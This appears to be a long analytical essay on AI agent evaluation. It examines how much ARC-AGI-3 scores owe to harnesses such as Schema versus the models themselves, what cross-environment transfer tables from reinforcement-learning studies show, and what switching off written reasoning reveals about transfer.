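In the standard harness, more reasoning raises the score a great deal. It also makes the run cheaper, because Astra needs fewer actions and so fewer calls to the model. With the adapter, more reasoning hardly changes the score. My best guess is that in the standard harness, without its earlier reasoning, the model has to rebuild its theory of the game at every turn, and more effort lets it rebuild more. But scores with the adapter are too close to 100 to show whether effort still matters there.

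According to ARC Prize, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. That figure must come from the runs with the adapter or similar ones, since an agent that efficient could hardly score as low as 62.7 per cent.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. In the game s5i5, it wrote "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", which Marcus quotes from ARC Prize's analysis. The note records the level, the direction a hub is pointing and the lengths of the moving parts. Astra also recorded which control performs which operation. With a record like this, a player can work out what a move will do before making it. The facts in the record come from the game, but the practice of building one came from the model, and neither harness instructed it to do so. Games with definite rules and a clear win suit a symbolic model, and Marcus expects Astra to do worse on open-ended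 tasks in the real world.

Astra's near-perfect score came from the combination of model and software, and the 37 points between its two results can't be assigned to either alone. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the score to the software, but the software wasn't enough for Sol. Zeng and colleagues found that Sol scored at most 20.2 per cent on the public games in the official harness, so a tripled score would be about 60 per cent at most. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on harder games with the same two kinds of help.

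### A harness that supplies a method

Zeng and colleagues' harness, also called Schema, helps the model remember and organises play around a program that the model writes to describe the game. The model can go through four steps any number of times.

1. It writes its current theory of the game as a program. One part of the program describes what is on the screen, and another states what each action does. Given the current situation and an action, the program predicts the next observation.
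2. The harness runs the program against every turn so far and lists the predictions that were wrong. The model revises the program until it fits the whole history.
3. The model chooses a target and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches it inside the program. The target can be winning the level, or a situation that would test an uncertain rule. The search uses up no actions in the game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first surprise it cancels the rest of the plan and hands control back to the model.

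In ls20, the program might predict that the symbol will still be orange after it touches a marker. If the symbol turns blue instead, the harness stops, the model adds a rule about colour to the program, and the new version must also fit all the earlier turns.

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with two other harnesses on the 25 public games, without changing the models' weights. In the official harness, which provides no tools, the models scored between 1.2 and 20.2 per cent. The other was each company's own coding harness, Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's, which lets the model keep notes and run code.

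| Model | Coding harness | Schema | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 34.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 40.7 |

Fable 5 completed all 25 games with Schema and 14 in Claude Code. With Schema, it took 57 per cent as many actions as the human baseline. The coding harnesses raised scores far above those in the official harness, even though they were built for programming rather than games.

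Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They ran these tests with Opus 4.8 on the ten public games where people needed the most actions, which they treated as the hardest.

| Version of Schema | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% | |
| Rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% | −14.1 |
| No check against past turns | 62.3% | −10.6 |
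| No planning inside the program | 59.2% | −13.7 |
| No check after each action | 52.4% | −20.5 |

Every part seems to help, but with only ten games, a drop of 10.6 points is about one whole game, so the ranking of the parts could easily change in a second run. The records of play make the results more convincing because they show what went wrong. Without the check against past turns, the model once changed its program to fit the current level, and the program's agreement with the history fell from 97.7 to 65.2 per cent. Without the check after each action, the model assumed in ls20 that refuelling stations could be reused. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

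Planning made the clearest difference on the fifth level of the same game. The model without a planner already had a program that correctly predicted all 252 earlier turns. It then worked out its route itself and took 233 actions, while the complete Schema took 65. Both versions understood the known rules about equally well, so the difference in score came from the planner. A model can therefore score low on ARC-AGI-3 even when it understands the rules well.

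Schema also worked outside ARC-AGI-3. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms with gems to collect. GPT-6 Astra, playing with Schema, learned in one room that a player on ice slides until something stops it or it reaches ordinary ground. About 25,000 actions later, it met a new ice maze in another room, added the layout to its program and planned a 38-action route to the gem. Every prediction along the way was correct. The harness had condensed the model's history at least 20 times in between, but the rule was still available because it was in the program. This is a small but clear case of transfer within one environment.

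### Harnesses built for known games

A harness can also fit some games better than others. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build general harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested them on the whole public set. Opus 4.6 scored zero on a version of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored zero with and without the harness. Neither game was among the three used to build the harnesses, so these two results show the harness working on one new game and failing on another. That is weaker than the conclusion in *ARC-AGI-3* that success with engineered harnesses doesn't carry over from seen to unseen games.

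They also show that a model can score zero on a task even when it has some of the abilities the task requires. Opus 4.6 could evidently read TR87's grids and write valid actions, since a harness of this kind would not have helped otherwise. The Duke harness let the model search its own history with code. A later, similar approach by Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 competition's paper track, according to Faisal.

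The competition is less useful for separating the model's contribution from the harness's, because entrants change both. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, running offline on a single graphics card. Its agents test hypotheses with short batches of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. This is close to Schema's method, except that the agents don't have to put everything into one program. Frieder also compressed the model heavily, and one of the selected entries switched after six hours to weights from further reinforcement learning. Nobody trained the weights on the test games.

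Frieder's best entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent. The public leaderboard is separate from the 25 public games, and neither result is comparable with Astra's because the competition uses its own hidden games and limits hardware. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices working together. That may well be right, but it means the score can't show what the original model could do.

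An earlier contest, the 2025 preview competition, shows that an agent can make progress with hardly any reasoning and no theory of what the game is about. Tufa Labs also won that contest, scoring 12.58 per cent on three hidden games with a small image network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had reached. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both entries as informed search, meaning that they explored as many actions as possible to find a winning combination.

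### Two interpretations of the gain

Suppose a new harness doubles an agent's score. One interpretation is that the extra success reflects reasoning the model could already do. The weights are the same, so the model can't have learned facts about the games from further training, and if the harness contains no such facts either, nothing has added task knowledge. Zeng and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion, writing that leading models "do not lack the ability to understand unfamiliar environments" and need the right harness to use what they know.

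I think the premise is right but the inference goes too far. Constant weights keep the model's stored knowledge constant, but the harness can still draw on that knowledge. Schema turns an unfamiliar game into a programming exercise, and models have seen an enormous amount of code, surely including many simulations of games on grids. It also checks the program automatically by comparing it with past turns. Schema therefore meets both of Chollet and colleagues' conditions for reliable success, coverage in the training data and a way to check answers, so someone who favours stored procedures as the explanation can accept all of Schema's results.

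On the rival interpretation, the harness's designers deserve the credit. Zeng and colleagues say that the work of scientists inspired the method of forming a theory, testing it against all the evidence and stopping at the first surprise. If the model wouldn't have followed this method unprompted, people supplied much of what the transferable-reasoning explanation attributes to the agent. By mid-2026 five other groups had built systems for ARC-AGI-3 that combine executable models, feedback and planning, and some of them cited earlier releases of Schema. It looks as though engineers are collectively discovering what works on these games.

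Yet Schema leaves the model to work out that the marker in ls20 rotates symbols, which features of the screen matter, and which experiment to try next. Astra's results with the provider adapter are also hard to credit to designers, because the adapter supplies memory but no advice on how to investigate a game, and the model built its symbolic notes anyway. Astra may have learned to do this from similar games in training, but the method would still have been in the model rather than in the software around it.

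### The comparison that would separate them

A tester could separate these interpretations by running the same model in a series of harnesses, each adding one thing to the previous one.

| Harness | What it adds | If the score rises here |
|---|---|---|
| Notes only | Nothing; this is the baseline | |
| Retained reasoning | Memory | The model could reason about the game but lost track of its work |
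| The same, with code | A way to calculate and simulate | The model had a workable approach but couldn't carry it out in text |
| The same, with a page of advice | The method, in words | The model didn't use the method without being told |
| Schema | Software that enforces the method | The model knew the method but didn't follow it consistently |

The games should be new to both the model and the people who wrote the harness, which rules out the 25 public ones. Every version should have the same limit on computation, or Schema might win only because it runs longer. The tester should repeat the runs and report both the score and the number of levels completed.

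Adding the page of advice is the most informative step. The page would tell the model to write the rules as a program, test the program on every past turn, use it to plan, and stop when a prediction fails. If the advice doesn't raise the score, and we can see from the records that the model was already doing these things without it, then the model came up with the method itself. If the score rises sharply, the model could apply the method but needed the designers to supply it. Nobody has published this comparison on hidden games.

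The closest published evidence comes from DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. Zeng and colleagues tested Astra on the 21 public games. At medium effort, Astra won 11 games in the basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 in the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. More reasoning thus reduced Schema's advantage from eight games to two, as one would expect if Astra can find a good method itself when it can reason for longer. But the comparison uses only the first and last rows of the table, and a difference of two games in 21 could be chance.

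Another check is to compare models within each harness. If the harness supplied most of the ability, weaker models should catch up with stronger ones when they use it. On the public games, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 13.3 points in Claude Code and 13.1 points in Schema, so the gap barely changed. Fable 5's score of 99.2 per cent left little room for its lead to grow, and harder games might have shown a larger lead.

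## Train in one environment and test in others

A tester who can train the model can check whether it learns anything general from practice by training it in the shop environment and seeing whether its score in the kitchen environment rises. Changing the harness can't show this, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

One pair of environments doesn't tell us much, so researchers build a *transfer table*. They make several copies of one starting model, train each copy in a different environment and test every copy in all of them. They then subtract the starting model's score from each result:

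change in B = score in B after training in A − starting model's score in B

When A and B are the same environment, the change shows how well the training worked. When they differ, a positive change is transfer and a negative one is a loss. Ranking the copies doesn't distinguish transfer from loss, because even the best copy may be worse than the starting model.

Two studies from early 2026 built such tables, using seven environments between them.

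| Environment | What the agent does | Study |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Finds and buys a product that matches a request | Both |
| ALFWorld | Finds, heats, cools, cleans and moves objects in a household | Both |
| SearchQA | Answers questions with the help of a search engine | Xi and colleagues |
| TextCraft | Makes Minecraft items from ingredients, using text commands | Xi and colleagues |
| BabyAI | Moves around a grid to reach, pick up or open things | Xi and colleagues |
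| Sokoban | Pushes a box onto a target without getting it stuck | Liu and colleagues |
| SciWorld | Carries out experiments in a simulated laboratory | Liu and colleagues |

### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

Xi and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. They tested each copy eight times on every test task and averaged the results. The table shows the 7B model's scores before training and the change in points after each kind of training.

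| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 | +3.1 |
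| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** | −3.2 |

The bold entries give the average gain in the environment where the copy trained, and the last column gives the average change elsewhere:

(57.9 + 14.9 + 47.3 + 65.4 + 21.8) / 5 = 41.5 points

(4.7 + 5.9 + 6.7 + 3.1 − 3.2) / 5 = 3.44 points

The agents gained about twelve times as much in the environment they trained in as in other environments. The 3B model's average gains were similar, at 50.7 points in its training environment and 3.32 points in others. Gains carried over much better to harder tasks in the same environment. A 7B copy that trained only on easy shopping tasks gained 60.1 points on the hard ones.

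BabyAI accounts for 62 per cent of the small total gain in environments where the copies were not trained. All four of the copies trained elsewhere improved on it, and the other sixteen results average a gain of only 1.65 points. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every turn, so an agent can do well by choosing sensibly from the list. It also has only 90 test tasks, so a change of two or three points could easily be chance.

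Xi and colleagues suggest that agents transfer well to BabyAI and TextCraft because those environments need little background knowledge. They attribute the poor results in ALFWorld and SearchQA to strict checking of commands and sparse feedback. But according to their list of features, TextCraft checks commands as strictly as ALFWorld, gives equally sparse feedback, and needs equally little background knowledge, so their explanation doesn't account for why agents transfer better to TextCraft than to ALFWorld.

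Their original abstract says that transfer to unseen environments is "weaker" than transfer within one environment. The abstract of the later conference version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls it "unstable". "Unstable" fits the table better, because 15 of the 20 changes in other environments are gains, but the changes range from −18.3 to +18.5.

### The best and worst transfers

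The best result came from training in SearchQA and testing in WebShop, where the 7B model's score rose from 28.59 to 47.07. Xi and colleagues attribute the gain to the habit, described earlier, of searching for the key details instead of the whole request. The smaller model gained 7.7 points with the same training and test environments.

Training in the shop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points, so the shared search box can't be all that matters. Searching is harder in SearchQA, because an agent often has to refine a query after the first attempt fails. A copy trained in ALFWorld repeated nearly identical searches in SearchQA until it failed. SearchQA training also raised the BabyAI score by 13.3 points, although BabyAI has no search box, and lowered the ALFWorld score by 9.8. The shared interface probably explains part of the best result, but it can't explain all the effects of SearchQA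 training.

The worst result came from training in BabyAI and testing in WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues blame this drop on BabyAI's list of valid actions.

Their own results give some reason to doubt this. The 3B model trained with the same list, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. The 7B model also gained slightly after BabyAI training in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which don't supply a list at each step. An agent that depended on the list should have struggled there too.

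The damage to the 7B model's shopping probably wasn't due to chance, though. In other runs, Xi and colleagues trained copies in two environments, one after the other. Adding BabyAI training lowered the WebShop score of a TextCraft-trained copy from 38.30 to 23.00, and that of an ALFWorld-trained copy from 34.31 to 25.68. The score of a copy that had already trained in WebShop barely changed. BabyAI training seems to interfere with shopping unless the agent has practised shopping first, but these runs don't show why.

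### A student test of the BabyAI explanation

Two Stanford students, Liu and Sjoqvist, tested the explanation for a course project, *How Does Scaffolding Affect Cross-Environment Generalization in LLM RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026). They trained two copies of the 3B model in BabyAI. The only difference was that one saw the list of valid actions at every turn, while the other saw only a few general examples of how to write an action.

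| Copy | BabyAI with the list | BabyAI without the list | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 18.8% | 1.3% |
| Trained with the list | 32.1% | 27.3% | 1.3% |
| Trained without the list | 32.3% | 28.1% | 1.3% |

If training with the list had made the agent depend on it, that copy should have lost more points than the starting model when the list was removed. It lost 4.8 points, while the starting model lost 8.5. The students also added a list of valid actions to ALFWorld, and scores stayed at 1.3 per cent. They concluded that the list doesn't cause the failure to transfer.

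The middle column is good evidence that this copy didn't depend on the list. The ALFWorld column is much weaker evidence, because 1.3 per cent is one game out of 80, so the score could hardly have fallen. Xi and colleagues found that training on BabyAI lowered the same model's ALFWorld score from 13.19 to 4.50, a loss that the students' test could not have detected.

The students tested neither the 7B model nor WebShop, so the project also leaves out the case that most needs explaining. They trained each copy once, and each gained about 5 points in BabyAI, compared with almost 25 for the 3B model in the original study. A model that learns so little may not have trained long enough to develop a bad habit. The project therefore counts against the list explanation for a lightly trained 3B model, but someone would have to repeat it with the 7B model in WebShop to settle the original case.

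Liu and Sjoqvist suggest instead that BabyAI teaches agents to go straight to the nearest plausible object. In one ALFWorld task, their trained agent had to heat an apple. It opened the fridge, found no apple, took a potato and repeatedly tried to put it in the microwave. An agent with that habit would behave this way, but the starting model also failed 79 of the 80 games, so the example doesn't show that BabyAI training caused the mistake.

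### Losses in every other environment

Liu and colleagues prepared two starting models from Llama-3.1-8B, which initially scored close to zero in both WebShop and SciWorld. The first had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its score there to 34.4 per cent. The second had a supervised warm-up, in which it imitated expert attempts at SciWorld and model-generated attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

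They then trained copies of each starting model for 150 steps, repeating every run with three random seeds. The table gives success rates for copies of the second starting model.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% | −4.7 |
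| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** | −2.2 |

On average, the copies gained 36.3 points in the environment they were trained in and lost 4.4 points in the others. All twelve scores in other environments fell, so the table shows no transfer. These scores fell least after training in SciWorld and most after training in ALFWorld.

Copies of the first starting model did worse. The WebShop score fell from 34.4 to about 15 per cent in copies trained in ALFWorld or Sokoban. Only two scores rose, both in Sokoban, by 1.5 and 0.3 points.

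The paper reports two different sets of WebShop scores for models trained in ALFWorld. One table gives 15.2 per cent for the first starting model and 30.5 for the second, while another gives 10.8 and 17.8. All four figures are below the starting scores, so WebShop performance fell after the training, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Rich observations and long plans

Liu and colleagues identified two properties of the training environments that are associated with smaller losses. *State information richness* is the amount of information an agent must process at each step, which they measured by the average number of characters in an observation. *Planning complexity* is the difficulty of putting together a long series of actions, which they measured by the average number of steps per attempt.

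| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 points |

The two environments with the smallest losses have long observations and long attempts, while WebShop has short attempts and ALFWorld has short observations. Realism doesn't seem to help, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved more performance than training on ALFWorld's household tasks.

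Both measurements are rough. Every failed attempt counts as 50 steps, the maximum, so the average mostly reflects how often the starting model fails. The environments with more steps per attempt are the ones where the starting model succeeds less often, so "planning complexity" could just mean difficulty for that model. Training might also change the model less in a hard environment.

The length of an observation depends partly on the format researchers choose. Liu and colleagues described Sokoban's small grid by listing the coordinates of every wall, because their model hardly improved with earlier researchers' more compact format. The longer format made Sokoban count as rich in information, although the puzzle was the same.

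They did rule out one simple explanation, that copies lose more in other environments when they learn more in the one they train in. When they trained copies in Sokoban for twice as long, the gain there rose from 35.7 to 68.4 points, but the average score in the other three environments fell only from 22.3 to 21.4 per cent. That was still above the 16.8 per cent after training in ALFWorld.

### Ways to limit the losses

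A correlation across four environments can't show that richer observations cause better preservation, so Liu and colleagues changed the observations directly. They added irrelevant details to about half of the training attempts, putting extra objects such as a dusty mug in the household and advertisements in the shop. The tasks and rewards stayed the same.

The added detail raised 11 of the 15 scores in other environments, lowered 3 and left 1 unchanged. For example, after WebShop training, the second starting model scored 25.8 per cent in ALFWorld with the advertisements and 17.0 without them. This was the only one of the 15 results above the starting model's score, which was 21.9 in this case. In the other 10 improved results, the added detail reduced how much the score fell during training. Copies of the first starting model trained in Sokoban scored 24.8 per cent in WebShop with the added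 detail and 15.0 without it, but the higher score was still almost 10 points below the starting model's.

The paper also reports percentage improvements, but those for the first starting model are larger than its success rates imply. After ALFWorld training, the total across the other environments rises from 29.2 to 35.0. This is an increase of 20 per cent, but the paper reports 32.6 per cent.

This experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it changes one thing at a time. But it adds irrelevant details, which an agent mainly has to learn to ignore, whereas most of a long observation in SciWorld may matter to the task. The experiment doesn't show that these two kinds of richness have the same effect.

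The supervised warm-up also limited losses, but only in the environments it covered. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent without the warm-up, and from 38.3 to 34.0 with it. WebShop made up only about 4 per cent of the warm-up examples, which still included failed attempts. The warm-up didn't cover Sokoban, and it led to a worse result there. After WebShop training, the Sokoban score was almost unchanged without the warm-up, at 12.8 per cent, but fell from 14.1 to 9.0 with it.

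A model can also keep its earlier skills when it trains in one environment after another. Xi and colleagues trained a 7B model in WebShop and then in TextCraft. It scored 82.50 in TextCraft, slightly more than a copy trained only there, and its WebShop score fell from 86.50 to 86.32 during the second stage.

The order of training can affect how well a model does in other environments. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave an ALFWorld score of 24.06, while the reverse order gave 14.06. The starting model scored 26.56, so both orders lowered the score, although Xi and colleagues describe the smaller drop as better generalisation.

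### Why one study found gains and the other losses

The two studies share only WebShop and ALFWorld. Even there, their results differ.

| Training and test | Xi and colleagues, 3B | Xi and colleagues, 7B | Liu and colleagues, first start | Liu and colleagues, second start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, then ALFWorld | 13.2 → 23.1 | 26.6 → 24.1 | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| ALFWorld, then WebShop | 15.3 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 34.3 | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |

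The choice of environments therefore can't be the whole explanation. But it does matter, because the Llama study had no equivalent of BabyAI, where almost any training helped.

The starting models also differed in their earlier training. The Qwen models came straight from their developer, while both Llama models had just been trained in some of the test environments. The first Llama model had learned WebShop in 20 steps, and a skill learned so recently may be easy to lose. Even after its WebShop score fell to 15.2 per cent, it was still well above the original Llama's score, which was close to zero, so the result would count as a gain if measured from the original model.

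Transfer results for one model may also not hold for another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that after identical mathematics training, the performance of a Qwen3 model and a Gemma-3 model changed in opposite directions on many other tasks. The comparison didn't involve agents in simulated worlds.

The set-ups also differ in several details. Xi and colleagues gave partial credit in WebShop and let the agent see its full history. Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes. Their printed prompts show the agent only its last one or two turns and list the permitted actions in all four environments. They also ran versions without written reasoning, but the results above come from agents that used it. Nobody has varied these details one at a time, so we can't say how much each affects the results.

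### Why a few environments can't identify the cause

Four environments can come in 24 different orders. A property that has nothing to do with transfer will therefore match the order of the losses by chance once in 24 tries, or once in 12 if the opposite order would also count as a finding. A researcher who examines ten unrelated properties has a 58 per cent chance of finding at least one match:

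1 − (11/12)¹⁰ = 0.58

Neither property that Liu and colleagues measured gives the right order by itself. Together they fit reasonably well, but combining properties makes it even easier to find a fit by chance. Liu and colleagues describe their evidence as "indicative rather than conclusive".

Five environments aren't enough either. Xi and colleagues describe each of theirs by five features, including strict checking of commands and the need for world knowledge. TextCraft and ALFWorld match on all five. Yet training the 3B model on ALFWorld raised its scores in the other environments by an average of 4.9 points, while training it on TextCraft lowered them by 0.7. For the 7B model, TextCraft did better. Unless the difference is due to chance, something other than these five features must explain it.

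BabyAI is the only one of the five environments with a list of valid actions, but it is also the only grid world and the one where the starting model scored highest. A comparison across environments can't separate the effects of these features. That requires changing one of them within BabyAI, as the students did.

### Training in many environments

With larger collections, researchers can train on one group of environments and test on another. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built 179 visual environments in ten categories. For six categories of puzzles that the model answers in one turn, they trained on all but two environments per category and tested on the ones left out.

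Scores rose in 25 of the 30 tests in a category other than the training one, and the average gain across all 30 was 3.8 points. As in the five-environment study, the gains were concentrated, with two of the six test categories, logic and cognition, accounting for more than three-quarters of the total.

Meng and colleagues conclude that training on varied skills transfers broadly, while narrow training can hurt. Their main example of varied training is cognition puzzles, which cover mental rotation and pattern completion. Training on these puzzles produces the largest total gain, but that total includes the gain on other cognition puzzles. Without that gain, cognition falls from first to fifth out of six. Geometry, their example of narrow training, stays last.

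They also trained and tested a model on four games that take many turns. Training in any one of the other three raised its score in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid safely, from 0.3 to between 26 and 45. A model that starts so close to zero may be failing for a simple reason, such as writing its moves incorrectly, and practice in almost any game could fix that. A tester could check this by training a copy of the model only to write valid moves and comparing its FrozenLake score with the others.

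Training on more environments doesn't always help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 visual environments and trained two Qwen3-VL models on either all 200 or a selection of 30. The table gives the models' scores in held-out environments.

| Training | 4B, one turn | 4B, many turns | 8B, one turn | 8B, many turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
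| Full pool | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 chosen at random | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

All the training transferred to one-turn puzzles, but only training on the last selection clearly transferred to environments with many turns for both models. To make that selection, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 label the abilities that agents used in each environment, such as identifying a target's position. They then chose environments that together covered 72 core abilities with little overlap, and avoided pairs whose training would push the model's weights in opposite directions. Without that last precaution, the 4B model's score in many-turn environments fell to 6.8, lower than before training.

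This supports the idea that agents learn abilities that several environments share. Every version had the same amount of computation, so a model that trained in 200 environments got much less practice in each than one that trained in 30. The results therefore don't show that a larger pool is worse in itself.

Whether an environment is shown as text or images also matters. Zhu and colleagues made text and image versions of the same environments and compared one model trained on all of them with separate models trained on each. Joint training lowered the average score from 70.4 to 69.5 with text, but from 48.4 to 43.2 with images. The rules were the same in both versions, so the extra interference must come from the images.

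Results are more consistently positive for agents that use software tools. *Agent-World* (2026) describes 1,978 environments built from databases and tools. It reports that the average score on parts of three separate tool-use tests rises with the number of training environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports steady gains as training grew from 50 to 75 and then 85 environments. It describes the smaller second gain as diminishing returns, but the second step also added fewer environments, 10 compared with 25.

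*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training a model on about 2,000 tasks drawn from a collection of 1,000 synthetic environments. After this stage, the model scored 7.8 points higher than before on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, and 9.8 points higher on Tau2-Retail, a test that takes place in a simulated shop. These gains are transfer because they are measured from the starting model and on tests separate from the training.

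Much of the gain may still come from familiarity with the interface. The training tasks and MCP-Atlas both use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. According to *Rufus-Air*, the model learns to plan several steps, write correct tool calls, read the results and recover from errors. Writing correct calls is specific to one kind of interface, while recovering from errors could help almost anywhere. A tester could estimate how much each contributes by giving the test tools a different call format and measuring how much of the gain remains.

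## Switch off the step-by-step reasoning

A transfer table shows where an agent's scores rise and fall after training, but not what the agent carried from one environment to another. If it carried a procedure that it works through in writing, it should succeed less often when it can't write out the steps. This test is an *ablation*, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure what changes.

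Removing the reasoning will probably lower some scores whether or not the claim is true, so the tester has to compare the drop in the shop with the drop in the kitchen. The shopping agent has practised so much in the shop that it may be able to choose the next click without reasoning, but it has no such practice in the kitchen. If reasoning explains its success in new environments, removing the reasoning should lower its score more in the kitchen than in the shop. A similar drop in both would suggest only that writing helps the agent to act.

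An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because removing the written steps doesn't necessarily remove the reasoning. Current models increasingly solve hard problems without writing the steps down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) links this ability to better pretraining.

### Training without written reasoning

Liu and colleagues repeated their training runs with reasoning switched off in both training and testing, so the agent replied with only a command. They used the same two starting models, one with brief practice in WebShop and one with a supervised warm-up. The table compares the runs with and without reasoning. "Total elsewhere" is the sum of the success rates in the other environments.

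| Starting model | Trained in | Gain at home, with reasoning | Gain at home, without | Total elsewhere, with reasoning | Total elsewhere, without | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ALFWorld | 47.2 | 51.2 | 29.2 | 8.3 | −72% |
| First | WebShop | 23.6 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 26.0 | +10% |
| First | Sokoban | 36.0 | 23.0 | 35.5 | 33.2 | −6% |
| Second | ALFWorld | 60.6 | 51.3 | 40.3 | 7.5 | −81% |
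| Second | WebShop | 28.7 | 14.5 | 39.8 | 28.0 | −30% |
| Second | Sokoban | 35.7 | 60.7 | 67.0 | 42.8 | −36% |
| Second | SciWorld | 20.2 | 17.5 | 67.6 | 52.7 | −22% |

The totals for the first model leave out SciWorld, where it scores close to zero. The total for the second model after ALFWorld training covers WebShop and Sokoban.

On average, the agents gained almost as much in their training environments without reasoning (35.1 points) as with it (36.0). In other environments, their average score was about a third lower without reasoning, at 11.7 per cent instead of 17.8. The transferable-reasoning explanation predicts this pattern.

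Two results account for 42 per cent of the difference in new environments, though. Both come from agents trained in ALFWorld and tested in WebShop, where the first model scored 15.2 per cent with reasoning and 0.8 per cent without it, and the second scored 30.5 and 1.0. Excluding these two results, the average score in new environments falls from 17.2 per cent with reasoning to 13.1 per cent without it, which is still a larger drop than in the training environment.

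The second model had scored 38.3 per cent in WebShop before its ALFWorld training, so even the agent that reasoned got worse at shopping. Reasoning preserved most of the model's shopping ability but did not improve it. Liu and colleagues call explicit reasoning essential for "transferring or preserving" skills in new environments, but their results support only the claim about preserving.

In 4 of the 17 comparisons, though, the agent did better without reasoning in environments it had not trained in. Three of those tests were in Sokoban. After WebShop training, for example, the first model solved 12.8 per cent of Sokoban puzzles with reasoning and 17.8 per cent without. The rise to 17.8 from its starting score of 12.5 per cent is the largest in any held-out environment in the study.

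### Falls of more than 200 per cent

The paper reports that in three runs, switching off reasoning lowered the second model's performance in environments it wasn't trained on by over 200 per cent, but a success rate can't fall by more than 100 per cent. After Sokoban training, switching off reasoning lowered the total across the other three environments from 67.0 to 42.8, a fall of 36 per cent rather than the 216.5 per cent given in the paper.

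The printed figure appears to be the growth in the *loss*. The starting model's total was 78.2, so training cost 11.2 points with reasoning and 35.4 without:

(35.4 − 11.2) / 11.2 = 216%

The loss roughly tripled, which is a sensible result, but the label is misleading. The same calculation gives values close to five of the other six printed figures. It also accounts for the 32.6 per cent improvement that Liu and colleagues credit to added detail after ALFWorld training.

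Raw scores are safer to quote than a percentage of this kind, which becomes very large when the loss with reasoning is small. The agent trained in SciWorld lost only 6.7 points elsewhere with reasoning, so a further 15 points, spread over three environments, comes out as more than 200 per cent.

### What else changes along with the reasoning

Liu and colleagues switched off reasoning in both training and testing, so a low WebShop score could mean that the training did damage or that the agent can't shop without writing out its reasoning. After training in SciWorld without reasoning, the second model still scored 32.5 per cent in WebShop, so it can shop without reasoning in writing. The drop to 1.0 per cent must therefore have something to do with ALFWorld training in particular. To separate the two explanations further, a tester would test the starting model and every trained copy both with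 and without reasoning.

The *output format* is one possible cause of the gap. An agent that produced only household commands for 150 training steps may keep writing "open" or "take" in a shop that accepts only "search" and "click". The tester can count the rejected commands, or have the software choose the nearest valid command in both conditions, and see how much of the gap remains.

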